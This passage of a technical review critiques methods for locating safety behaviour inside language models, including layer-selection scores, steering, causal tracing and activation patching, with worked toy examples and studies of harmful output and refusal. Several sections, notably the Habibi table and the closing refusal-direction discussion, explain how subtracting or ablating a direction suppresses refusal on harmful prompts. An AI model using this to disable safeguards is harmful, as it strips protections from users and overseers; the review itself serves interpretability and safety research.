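where $t$ comes from the words "Yes" and "No" themselves and $b^i$ from the behavior under study. "Yes" is the answer that shows the behavior in half of their examples, and "No" is in the other half. The sign of $t$ therefore alternates, and averaging over the examples removes it. DINM has only one example, so it has nothing to average. More examples wouldn't help much either, because Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to open every safe response with an apology, and the wording would push the difference the same way each time.

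These effects of format can be large. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) found that steering directions computed from contrasting answers acted more on an answer's position among the options than on its meaning. In the second half of the models, this effect was stronger in later layers, even when the researchers made the directions the same length at every depth.

A prompt contrast avoids the shared-prompt problem. It compares hidden states at the end of two different prompts, before any reply exists, so the comparison includes whatever determines the first word of the reply. But the prompts differ in more than harmfulness. Researchers often take the harmful ones from a collection of jailbreak tests and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday tasks, and these differ in topic, wording and length. Tripathy and Buckmann could change only the name in an application, but a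 harmful request can't become harmless without changing what it asks for. Comparing harmful requests that a model refused with harmful requests that it answered would help, though the refused ones may simply be more blatant.

### A model with four layers

The layer with the highest score can be far from the layer that makes the output safe, as in this small invented model. Each hidden state has two numbers, and the output is safe if the first exceeds 0.5. In the unsafe run, the layers add nothing. In the safe run, layer 2 adds 1 to the first number, while the other layers change only the second, which has no effect on safety and might record that the text is an apology.

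The last three columns show the output after a change to the unsafe run. For simplicity, we assume that a change does not affect what later layers compute.

| Layer | Adds in the safe run | Total difference | Divergence score | Copy this layer's addition | Copy the whole hidden state | Add (1, 0) here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | 0.50 | unsafe | unsafe | safe |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 1.12 | safe | safe | safe |
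| 3 | (0, 2) | (1, 2.5) | 2.69 | unsafe | safe | safe |
| 4 | (0, 3) | (1, 5.5) | 5.59 | unsafe | safe | safe |

DINM's rule picks layer 4, but the causal locus is layer 2, the only layer whose own addition makes the output safe. Copying the whole hidden state works from layer 2 onward because every later state still contains what layer 2 added. Adding (1, 0) at any layer also makes the output safe, so the rule finds a usable edit site, but a random choice of layer would too.

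If layers 1 and 2 traded places, the cause would move to layer 1 and the rule would still pick layer 4.

### Can a better score repair the rule?

Researchers have used several other scores to compare layers. Each deals with some of these problems.

Dividing the difference by the average length of the two hidden states, as Tripathy and Buckmann also did, corrects for general growth. Suppose both runs of the four-layer model also contain a third number, which is the same in both and doubles from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8. The corrected scores are 0.47, 0.52, 0.61 and 0.63, so layer 4 still has the highest score. Cosine distance, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length, gives 0.11, 0.13, 0.17 and 0.18. Neither score removes the difference a layer inherited from earlier layers, or distinguishes the number that affects safety from the number that doesn't.

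Scoring only what each layer adds removes the difference carried over from earlier layers. In the example, the remaining differences have lengths 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and layer 4 again has the largest because it adds the most. In a real model, late layers tend to add longer vectors. A layer may also add something different in the two runs only because its input already differed, in which case the difference began in an earlier layer.

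With many examples, researchers can use Cohen's $d$, which divides the difference between two groups' averages by the typical spread within a group. If the groups average 4 and 2 along some direction and the spread is 1, then $d$ is 2, and it stays at 2 if every number becomes ten times larger. Cohen's $d$ also gives little weight to differences that vary from one example to the next. But it doesn't discount consistent differences, so if every safe response is an apology, a layer whose hidden states distinguish apologies from other responses will score very well. Probe accuracy has the same weakness, and once several layers reach 100%, it can't be used to rank those layers.

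Dang and Ngo select layers with a yes-or-no test instead of ranking them. They project the average harmful and the average harmless hidden state onto a single direction, and steer every layer where one projection is positive and the other negative. The length of the hidden states no longer affects the selection, and most layers where the two groups barely differ are excluded. But the result depends on where zero lies. A layer with averages of +1 and −1 is selected, while one with averages of 5 and 3 is not, even though the difference is the same. In the four-layer model, the unsafe run stays at zero, so this test would select no layer. Their steering method worked well on eight models, but it also changed how the steering was done, so its success can't be attributed to the selection alone.

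More generally, hidden states from unmodified runs do not show which of their differences the rest of the model uses. Suppose the four-layer model's output were safe whenever the *second* number exceeded 2.75. Copying layer 4's addition would then make the output safe, and copying layer 2's no longer would, even though every hidden state, and therefore every score above, would be unchanged.

### Separability and cause in one model

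Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, compared a score, Cohen's $d$, with causal tests. They needed to find a layer involved in refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers. They computed a refusal direction at each layer from 484 harmful and 484 harmless prompts, using the hidden state at the token that ends the user's turn. They then ranked the layers by $d$.

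They then tested the top eight directions on 16 more harmful prompts and 16 more harmless ones. For harmful prompts, they subtracted each direction from the hidden states and counted how often the model still refused. For harmless prompts, they added each direction and counted how often the model began to refuse. They also used KL divergence to measure how much the intervention changed the model's normal output. The counts below come from their reported rates.

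| Layer | Cohen's $d$ | Harmful prompts still refused after subtraction | Harmless prompts refused after addition | Disturbance (KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.31 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 2.45 | 7 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.079 |
| 7 | 2.49 | 9 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 0.143 |
| 8 | 2.45 | 1 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0.050 |
| 9 | 2.42 | 0 of 16 | 14 of 16 | 0.053 |
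| 10 | 2.39 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 0.038 |
| 11 | 2.27 | 3 of 16 | 6 of 16 | 0.044 |

Layer 7 separated harmful from harmless prompts best, but the model still refused more than half of the harmful prompts after subtraction at that layer. At layer 10, which ranked only fifth in separability, subtraction eliminated refusal and addition produced it in all but one case. Habibi and colleagues chose layer 10 and concluded that separability at layers such as 7 reflects "a correlate of harmfulness" and does not show where the model computes refusal.

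The contrast between layers 7 and 10 is too large to be due to chance, even with 16 prompts. The choice of layer 10 over layer 9 is based on one prompt and a somewhat smaller disturbance. The values of $d$ are also very close together, so the ranking within this group may not mean much. A fairer test of separability would have included layers where separability was low. The score narrowed 28 layers to eight, and two of them passed.

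Habibi and colleagues subtracted 2.1 times the component of each hidden state along the direction. This reverses the component, whereas subtracting it once would remove it, which is enough to test whether refusal needs the direction. The table also uses one strength for all layers, although a change of the same size has less effect where hidden states are longer. Habibi and colleagues report that layer 7 failed at every strength they tried, but addition never worked at layer 8 even though it worked well at layers on both sides, which suggests that the numbers are sensitive to such details.

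Their test shows only that the model's refusals depend on information present at layer 10, wherever that information came from. They call layer 10 the "genuine causal locus" of refusal, but the test can't show that in the sense used here.

A later step in the same study separates harm from refusal more clearly. Habibi and colleagues broke down the hidden states at layer 10 into thousands of features, kept the 75 that differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts, and fitted a linear model to predict refusal from them. On harmful prompts alone, it was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 62.6% for always guessing the more common outcome. Most of the features with the largest weights responded to harmful content but predicted that the language model would comply. The linear model was crude, as they acknowledge, but the result suggests that features can separate harmful requests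 from harmless ones and still be poor predictors of which harmful requests the language model will refuse.

### Do high-scoring layers steer better?

A larger body of evidence comes from steering, where researchers add a direction to hidden states and also have to choose a layer. Several have checked whether a score computed in advance predicts how well steering works.

Some results favor scores. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six models on 38 sets of multiple-choice questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. Their score divides the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the total variance within the groups. In each model, its correlation with the effect of steering was between 0.69 and 0.82. Across models, the correlation was still 0.74 after they controlled for the layer or for the set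 of questions. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) used $d'$, which is similar to Cohen's $d$, and found that steering at the highest-scoring layers achieved most of the improvement that steering at the best layer did. When models wrote free text instead of choosing an answer, this result depended on which token the researchers had used to compute the direction.

A correlation like this can arise even if the score doesn't show where the model computes the behavior. Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial data in which they knew the true direction of a feature, and their score closely tracked how well the average difference recovered it (a rank correlation of 0.91). A high score may therefore mean that the average difference is a good estimate of the direction, which is useful for steering regardless of where the model computes the behavior. Bhattarai and Alhanai describe their evidence as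 correlational. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that $d'$ predicted steering success across 36 datasets, which helps in judging which behaviors can be steered but not necessarily at which layer.

Choosing layers by score also worked poorly in other comparisons. Nguyen and colleagues steered five models toward six personality traits, using one, two or three layers at a time. Layers chosen for separability alone did worse than randomly chosen layers in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and number of layers, although four of those gaps were under half a percentage point. In Qwen2.5-3B, steering at the most separable layer lowered the average probability of the desired answer to 61.1%, from 64.3% without steering.

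Probes have a similarly mixed record:

- In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which handles sound and images as well as text, *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that probes for emotion carried over best to text at layer 27. Steering toward joy at that layer raised the measured joy by only 0.02, about as much as a random direction did. The same push at layer 18 raised it by 0.15.
- *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) found no correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering for speaker gender in the speech model Whisper, where the best layers were 9 for the probe and 23 for steering. For speaker age in another speech model, HuBERT, the correlation was 0.64 and the best layers were neighbors, 13 and 12.
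- In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering at the layer chosen by probe accuracy did not change the model's behavior. The shift faded within a few layers, but lasted to the output when the researchers steered a range of layers.

The last result suggests that looking for a single best layer may be a mistake. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the causal effect was spread over several layers. It therefore uses one layer to detect a behavior and five neighboring layers to steer it, with a separate measure for each choice.

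When researchers choose layers by measured effect, they often choose ones far from the end of the model. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tried steering at every layer of four models for seven behaviors. The chosen layers were all between 35% and 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B Instruct, and between 63% and 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. One of the Llama models was Llama 2 7B Chat, which Wang and colleagues had edited with DINM. Steering its refusals worked best at the fourteenth layer, while DINM's rule had most often selected layer 29. Steering and weight editing may work best at different layers, but a gap of 15 layers is hard to reconcile with the idea that the largest difference marks the layer that matters most for safety in general.

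Middle layers aren't always the best place to steer, though. When Nguyen and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B toward conscientiousness, the desired answer had a probability of 52% with steering at layers 21 to 23 and 85% at layers 33 to 35, near the end. They added each layer's difference at its original length, so larger differences in the late layers may have contributed to the higher probability.

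### The case for the largest difference

The rule has the advantage of needing only one example, one run of the model on each of two responses, and one subtraction per layer. Cohen's $d$ and probes need many examples, and causal tests need many additional runs. Wang and colleagues call their method for locating toxicity "relatively simple" and say that more robust methods are necessary.

There is also a good argument that the score must pick up some effect of whatever caused the difference in behavior. A model computes its next token from the last hidden state, so if two prompts lead to different predictions, their final hidden states must differ. In the four-layer example, the 1 that layer 2 added is still there at layer 4, and an edit at layer 4 can use it.

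But the argument shows only that the difference is greater than zero, not that it is largest where the cause is or that the cause accounts for most of it. The trace may also change form as it passes through later layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate steering vector for each layer of a model to improve its reasoning. A shift added at an early layer persisted in later hidden states, but it was nearly perpendicular to the vectors that worked best at those layers, so measuring along those vectors would have barely detected it.

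The argument is even weaker for DINM. It applies to two prompts that make a model behave differently, but DINM compares two responses that the researchers supplied. Whether the model itself would comply or refuse is determined at the end of the shared prompt, where the two runs are identical, so the difference in hidden states doesn't reflect it.

Measuring effects directly may also take less time than one would expect. Nguyen and colleagues compared their score, which needs no trial steering, with a method that learns from trial runs which layers to steer for each input. Their score took an average of 8.4 minutes per model for all six personality traits, and the trial-based method took 15.9 minutes. The trial-based method raised the average probability of the desired answer from 78.9% to 81.3%.

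## What do causal tracing and activation patching measure?

To find out which differences in hidden states a model uses, researchers have to change something inside the model and observe its output. Meng, Bau and colleagues did this for facts in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), using causal tracing, the best-known way to argue that a model computes something in a particular place.

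### Three runs of one sentence

Causal tracing starts with a sentence that the model completes correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model processes it three times.

1. In the clean run, nothing changes, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer, so the model loses track of the subject.
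3. In the restored run, they add the noise again, but at one layer and one token they overwrite the hidden state with the saved clean one. Later layers then compute from this mixture.

If $o$ is the correct answer, the total effect (TE) of the corruption and the indirect effect (IE) of the restored hidden state are

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o), \qquad \mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

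In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so the total effect was 0.922. If restoring one hidden state raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), that state's indirect effect would be 0.399, or 43% of the total.

Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Restoring hidden states in the last layers at the end of the sentence also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from those states.

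A further test gives better evidence about the MLP blocks than these peaks do. Meng and colleagues restored a hidden state but kept the later MLP outputs at that token fixed at their corrupted values. Restoring the state at the lowest layers then no longer helped the model recover the correct answer, while restoring it at higher layers helped nearly as much as before. The early hidden states had helped only because MLP blocks in the middle layers could process them.

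### Restoring and corrupting

Copying clean values into a corrupted run can identify different parts of the model than copying corrupted values into a clean run.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that receives both words produces "Prize". If the prompt is corrupted to two random words, restoring the head's output doesn't bring back "Prize", because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output does, so a search by restoring would find only the neuron. A search by corrupting would find the head, the neuron and both words, because corrupting any one of them in the clean run stops the circuit from producing "Prize".

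Restoring a clean value therefore roughly tests whether a component is sufficient. The test is only approximate because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's effect, and the rest of the model still has to turn that value into an answer. Corrupting a value roughly tests whether the component is necessary, but another part may compensate, and an unusual replacement value may itself do damage. In GPT-2 XL, restoring the clean state at layer 15 recovered nearly half of what the noise had removed, but this doesn't show that the model would fail without that state.

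### How much to copy

A patching experiment can also succeed for a trivial reason. Let $H_\ell$ be the hidden states at all token positions after layer $\ell$. The later layers compute the output from these and from nothing else that differs between the runs, so the output is some function $F_\ell(H_\ell)$. Copying all of them from run B into run A gives

$$F_\ell\big(H_\ell^{B}\big) = \text{output of run } B \qquad \text{for every layer } \ell$$

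*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves this for prompts of equal length with matching positions. Such a patch has the full effect at layers 1, 15 and 32 alike, so it doesn't show which layer computes the behavior. In the four-layer example, copying the state after layer 1 failed only because the example kept later layers from responding to the change. Patching only the last token's hidden state after the last layer also has the full effect, because that state alone determines the next token. Patching only the last token at each layer and choosing the layer with the largest effect would therefore tend to select one near the end, much as DINM's rule does.

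An informative test copies only part of a layer, such as one position, one attention head or one MLP output. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a small Qwen model on two movie reviews that differed in an adjective and a verb. Copying the hidden state of either word at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. Such results aren't always shares of a fixed total, because a run that mixes two inputs can move the answer further than either input would alone. At two layers of Pythia-410m, copying only the adjective and verb positions had about 120% of the effect of copying the whole layer.

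Restoring several layers at once makes the location of an effect less precise. Hase and colleagues explain that causal tracing usually restores a window of adjacent layers (ten in the Space Needle example) and plots the result at the center of the window. An effect plotted at layer 15 may therefore come from the combined restoration of layers 10 to 19.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared patching single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL with patching windows of adjacent layers. Patching one layer at a time produced a fairly weak peak. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers in a window may do something jointly that none can do alone, or patching the window may keep corrupted information from getting through. In both cases the effect comes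 from the whole window, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to the middle layer.

### The choice of corruption and metric

Besides adding noise to prompts, Zhang and Nanda corrupted them by replacing the subject with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower", using 145 pairs of factual prompts. The effect of MLP outputs peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak nearly disappeared with replacement. Across window sizes, noise gave peaks two to five times as high as replacement did.

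They looked for the reason in indirect object identification, a task already studied in detail in GPT-2 small. For example, after reading that Mary and John visited a store, the model has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Attention heads called S-Inhibition heads signal which name to ignore, and later heads called Name Movers copy the other name to the end. On normal prompts, the Name Movers gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention. When the researchers added noise, these heads gave the two names 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads fully repaired the answer when the researchers had swapped names, but repaired only about half of it when they had added noise.

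Noise thus seems to disrupt attention heads as well as hide a name, and restoring one part can't repair all the other disruption. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. But if a layer stands out under only one type of corruption, that is weak evidence that the computation happens there.

The results also depend on the metric. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, its logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda note that adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. When Zhang and Nanda swapped names, the correct name had a probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run. Since a probability can't fall below zero, an attention head that reduces the correct name's probability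 could lower it by at most 0.03, and they missed one such head for this reason.

Both papers prefer the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus a wrong answer's. But a corrupted run is often confident in the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model makes it less confident, which raises the logit difference and looks like an improvement. This weakness matters for safety research, where pseudo-detoxification is a similar problem.

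### Later layers compensate

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 1,209 factual prompts to measure how strongly later layers make up for an ablated one in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model. They replaced one layer's attention output with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the answer's logit. In their examples, a later attention layer contributed more when they ablated an earlier one. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation.

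In the middle layers, these two responses made up for about 70% of the lost logit. Ablation may therefore understate a layer's importance in the intact model by more than two thirds. The compensation occurred even though the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected as the cause.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same effect beyond factual recall, on ordinary text and across several model families, though it was imperfect and noisy. Some of the effect comes from the rescaling step, because removing one part's addition makes the hidden state shorter and rescaling then enlarges what remains. But rescaling can't explain all of it. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compared ablations with random disturbances of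 the same size in an image model, and found that compensation depended on what the block had computed.

Two studies disagree about what compensation is. In the name task, removing three Name Movers lowered the correct name's margin of 2.57 by only 0.28, because eight backup heads took over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds such backups by ablating each head once with the main heads present and once with them removed, then looking for heads that matter more in the second case. When the researchers removed the main heads and held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell sharply, which is strong evidence that the backups respond to the removal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that some apparent repair can occur without such a response, because certain heads already push against the answer in the intact model and push less when there is less to oppose. Both explanations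 can be right, since the name task involves heads of both kinds.

The second paper also treats ablating with zeros and ablating with average values as different strengths of the same intervention, which is another reason two ablation studies of the same part can disagree.

Compensation is one case of a broader limitation. Patching one part at a time can't show whether its effect would stay the same if another part also changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show why. In a simplified version of their argument, head A outputs a number $a$, head B outputs $b$, both are normally 0, and B copies A unless someone patches it. Two possible mechanisms are

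$$y = a + b \qquad \text{and} \qquad y = a + b + a(b - a)$$

Patching A makes $b$ equal to $a$, and patching B leaves $a$ at 0, so the extra term is zero in both cases. The two mechanisms therefore give the same output in every experiment on a single head. But setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to 3 gives 4 under the first mechanism and 6 under the second.

In real models the two heads rarely have such an exact relationship. Kadu and colleagues found that an interaction of this kind was more than ten times as visible when they patched both parts together in 171 of 185 runs on three models. They also directly tested the link from an S-Inhibition head to a Name Mover. In the median run, changing the earlier head shifted the later head's effect by 2.62% of its usual size, so the single-head measurement was a good guide there. They call that result exploratory.

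### Patching a single direction

A single MLP block handles many kinds of information, so researchers often patch only one direction in its activations. They can train this direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts it until copying the values along it from another run changes the model's answer as intended.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that activation patching can make a part of a network look responsible for a behavior when it isn't. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into three numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third. Since the second is always zero, the output normally depends only on the third. Inputs 1 and 5 give (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying the third number from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But copying along the diagonal between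 the first and second numbers gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5. This patch changes the output because it uses the difference in the first number, which the network ignores, to change the second, which is normally zero.

They then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 small on the name task, at a layer where earlier work had found that the MLP block contributed almost nothing. The middle column below shows how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed.

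| Copied from the other run | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that affects the MLP's output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole hidden state | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the hidden state | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly strengthened the preference for the correct answer, while copying only one direction in them removed nearly half of that preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the researchers left out the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores. They think the direction in the hidden state, however, does represent the names' positions.

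In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that a model's activations naturally vary in ways that later parts of the model ignore, so even a faithful direction may include some of that variation. They also argue that flipping 4.2% of answers amounts to finding nothing. Their other objection is that, in a separate experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same pair. Makelov and colleagues had defended their metric by arguing that several parts of a model often share a task, so one part can matter even if changing it alone doesn't flip the answer.

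The reply's main example supports neither side, because in this toy network the test doesn't distinguish the faithful direction from the dormant-pathway direction. Wu and colleagues apply the test to the network's third number, keep only the part that affects the output, and get 1.8 instead of 5, so the test seems to reject the faithful direction. But they don't rescale that part to length 1, which patching along a direction requires. With this correction, the output is 5 again. The dormant-pathway direction also gives 5, because the output depends on only one combination of the three numbers.

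The disagreement is largely about what to call the result. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, intervening on the MLP flipped about 4% of answers, and intervening on the hidden state flipped 70%. They concluded that the MLP holds hardly any information about the names' positions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz explain more generally how a part can have a larger effect than the whole. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the two runs' hidden states, and let $w$ be the gradient, which describes how the output responds to a small change in each number. For small differences, copying along a direction $d$ of length 1 has an effect of about

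$$e(d) \approx (d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Suppose $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (0, 1)$, so the runs differ only in a number that doesn't affect the output. Copying along one diagonal has an effect of +0.5, and copying along the other has an effect of −0.5. Copying the whole state has no effect because these cancel, but a method that searches for the largest effect will find the +0.5.

Such excesses are common. In six small models, directions trained with the usual DAS objective on a movie-review sentiment task had 2.0 to 4.8 times the effect of replacing the entire input. Training directions to match the real effect instead of maximizing it removed most of the excess. Anyone who reports a learned direction should therefore also report the effect of copying the whole state at the same place, which involves no training.

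### Estimating effects with gradients

Exact patching needs a new run for every part and position, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. For a prompt of 50 tokens and a model with 32 layers, testing each attention and MLP output separately takes 3,200 runs. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects at once from the two original runs and one calculation of gradients:

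$$\text{estimated effect} = \big(h^{\text{clean}} - h^{\text{corrupted}}\big) \cdot \nabla_h M$$

Here $M$ is the metric, and $\nabla_h M$ is its gradient at the activation $h$ in the corrupted run. The estimate assumes that $M$ changes at a constant rate as the activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one.

Estimating a part's effect from the gradient goes wrong when the response is curved. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example in which the output is $1 - e^{-5x}$ and $x$ moves between 0 and 1. The true change is 0.993. The gradient at 1 is only 0.034 because the curve has flattened, so an estimate made there would make the part look irrelevant. The gradient at 0 is 5, about five times the true change. Averaging the gradient along the path gives the right answer but takes more computation.

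Attention is especially prone to this because attention weights flatten out near 0 and 1. *AtP* (2024) found many important parts that the estimate missed, particularly among the keys and queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. It therefore calculates the change in attention weights exactly and uses gradients only for the steps after that. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that estimated effects matched measured effects fairly weakly ($R^2 = 0.27$) and were about twice as large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order correction, which accounts for some of the curvature.

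Gradient estimates are still useful for choosing which parts of the model to patch exactly. Exact patching can then rule out false positives, but it won't catch parts that the estimate missed, because they won't be tested.

### What a patching result supports

A careful statement of a patching result includes the contrast, the metric and the unit. For example, Meng and colleagues found that when noise hides the subject, restoring GPT-2 XL's hidden state at the subject's last token in layer 15 raises the probability of the correct answer by 8.7 percentage points on average. This doesn't by itself show that layer 15 stores the fact, and a separate experiment is needed to test whether it is a good layer to edit.

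The choice of which prompts to compare is the biggest limit on what patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda compare a prompt about Angela Merkel, with the answer "Germany", to one about Joe Biden, with the answer "America". Patching between them can find parts of the model that distinguish the two people. It can't find a part that makes the answer a country, because that part does the same thing in both runs. Similarly, if a model answers both a harmful request and a harmless one with step-by-step instructions, patching between them could miss the parts that write instructions, even if the harmful reply depends on them.

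## Where do causal tests place harmful output and refusal?

Most of the patching experiments described so far dealt with facts or names. In *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, Ganguli and Moraffah (2026) applied the method to harmful text. They took harmful requests from the widely used AdvBench collection and had a language model make each one harmless by changing a few words. For example, a request for a tutorial on making a bomb became a request for a tutorial on making a book.

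They ran six Qwen and Llama models, with between 1 and 7 billion weights, on both prompts. Then they repeated the harmful run, replacing some internal values with those from the harmless run. The indirect effect of a part $M$ is how far this moved the next-token probabilities toward the harmless ones:

$$\mathrm{IE}(M) = \lVert P_{\text{harmful}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1 - \lVert P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{harmless}} \rVert_1$$

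The bars with a subscript 1 stand for the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. This distance ranges from 0 to 2. Suppose the next word after the harmful prompt is "explosive" with probability 0.9 and "paper" with probability 0.1, and the harmless prompt reverses these, so the distance is 1.6. A patch that changes the harmful prompt's probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the distance to 1.0, so its effect is 0.6. A patch that gives an unrelated third word probability 1 increases the distance to 2, so its effect is −0.4. A negative effect can therefore mean that the patch simply damaged the model.

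In all six models, the effect was close to zero in the middle layers, positive in the late layers and negative in the last layer. Patching the output of a single late MLP block had an effect of about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.05 and 0.01 in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B. Patching attention blocks mostly had effects near zero, with negative values in the first and last layers. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful output arises in the late layers, mainly in MLP blocks, and that the final layer acts as a gate that determines whether the model produces it or refuses.

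### What did the layer test replace?

As described, the layer test replaces every hidden state at one layer with its counterpart from the harmless run. But Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, for prompts with matching token positions, such a patch has the full effect at every layer. The reported effects vary with depth and turn negative at the end, so the experiment seems to have replaced something else. Replacing only the last token's hidden state can't explain the negative effects either, because doing so after the final layer also has the full effect.

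The results would make more sense if the patch replaced only what each layer adds to the running sum. A middle layer usually adds little compared with the sum, so replacing its addition would change little, while the last few layers add relatively more. The last layer's addition in the harmless run was also computed from that run's sum, so combining it with the harmful run's sum could give probabilities that resemble neither run.

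Alternatively, the token positions may not have lined up. If the two prompts in a pair split into different numbers of tokens, some states would be copied to the wrong positions. Either explanation would account for the last layer's negative effect without assuming a gate. The study doesn't give enough detail to tell which is right, so its layer results are hard to interpret.

The MLP results are more reliable, because for these Ganguli and Moraffah specify that they replaced a block's output before the model added it to the sum. By this measure, late MLP blocks mattered more than attention blocks. Attention may still be important, because in many of the prompts the harmful words come well before the end, and only attention can bring information about them to the last token. If attention blocks in many layers do this, patching one of them will have little effect.

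### What the next word can show

The measured difference also probably has little to do with safety. Ganguli and Moraffah looked more closely at the bomb and book prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, whose 28 layers they number from 0. The effect was 0.11 at layer 20, 0.26 at layer 22, 0.13 at layer 24 and −0.08 at layer 27, the last layer.

Before patching, the most likely next token was "calor", which might be the start of "calorimeter". Patching layer 22 changed it to "shelter". The paper describes changes like this as bypassing safety guardrails, but neither token begins a refusal or a set of instructions. The model seems to have been continuing the user's sentence, as it did with another prompt, where its output began ", including children,".

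Requests about a bomb and a book also differ in topic, which would affect the next word even if both were harmless. Running the same test on a book and a cake would show how much of the late peak is related to harm. The effect was also largest for the last quarter of the prompt's tokens, where Ganguli and Moraffah suggest that phrases such as "in a video game" change the meaning of a request. But states near the end would probably matter most for any prompt, because the model predicts the next token from the last position.

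They also tried using their result as a defense, by steering the three layers with the largest effects toward harmless hidden states. Defense against harmful prompts improved modestly, by about 4%. Without a comparison to the same steering at other layers, we can't tell whether the choice of layers contributed to the gain.

### Few neurons or many?

Ganguli and Moraffah then patched small groups of neighboring activations within each MLP block. In a model with 2,048 activations per MLP block, groups of two give 1,024 patches per layer. The average effects were tiny, on the order of $10^{-4}$, and in most models the late layers did not stand out significantly. Because single groups had no significant effect while whole layers did, they concluded that a highly sparse set of neurons controls harmful output.

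A mechanism spread over the whole layer would give the same result. If effects simply add up, an effect of 0.15 shared equally by 1,024 blocks is about 0.00015 per block, which is the scale they report. If ten blocks produced the whole effect, each would have an effect of 0.015, a hundred times as large, but the average over the layer would still be 0.00015. So the average can't show whether few neurons are involved or many. That would require looking at the largest individual effects, or patching larger and larger groups until the full effect appears. Removing weights and measuring what the model can no longer do, as Orgad and colleagues did, is a more direct test.

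### The refusal direction and its revisions

Researchers have tested refusal much more than the production of harmful text. Most of this work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, which in 2024 reported a single direction that mediates refusal in each of 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer to suppress refusal. They made models refuse harmless requests by adding it only at the layer it came from, which shows that later layers could still use it.

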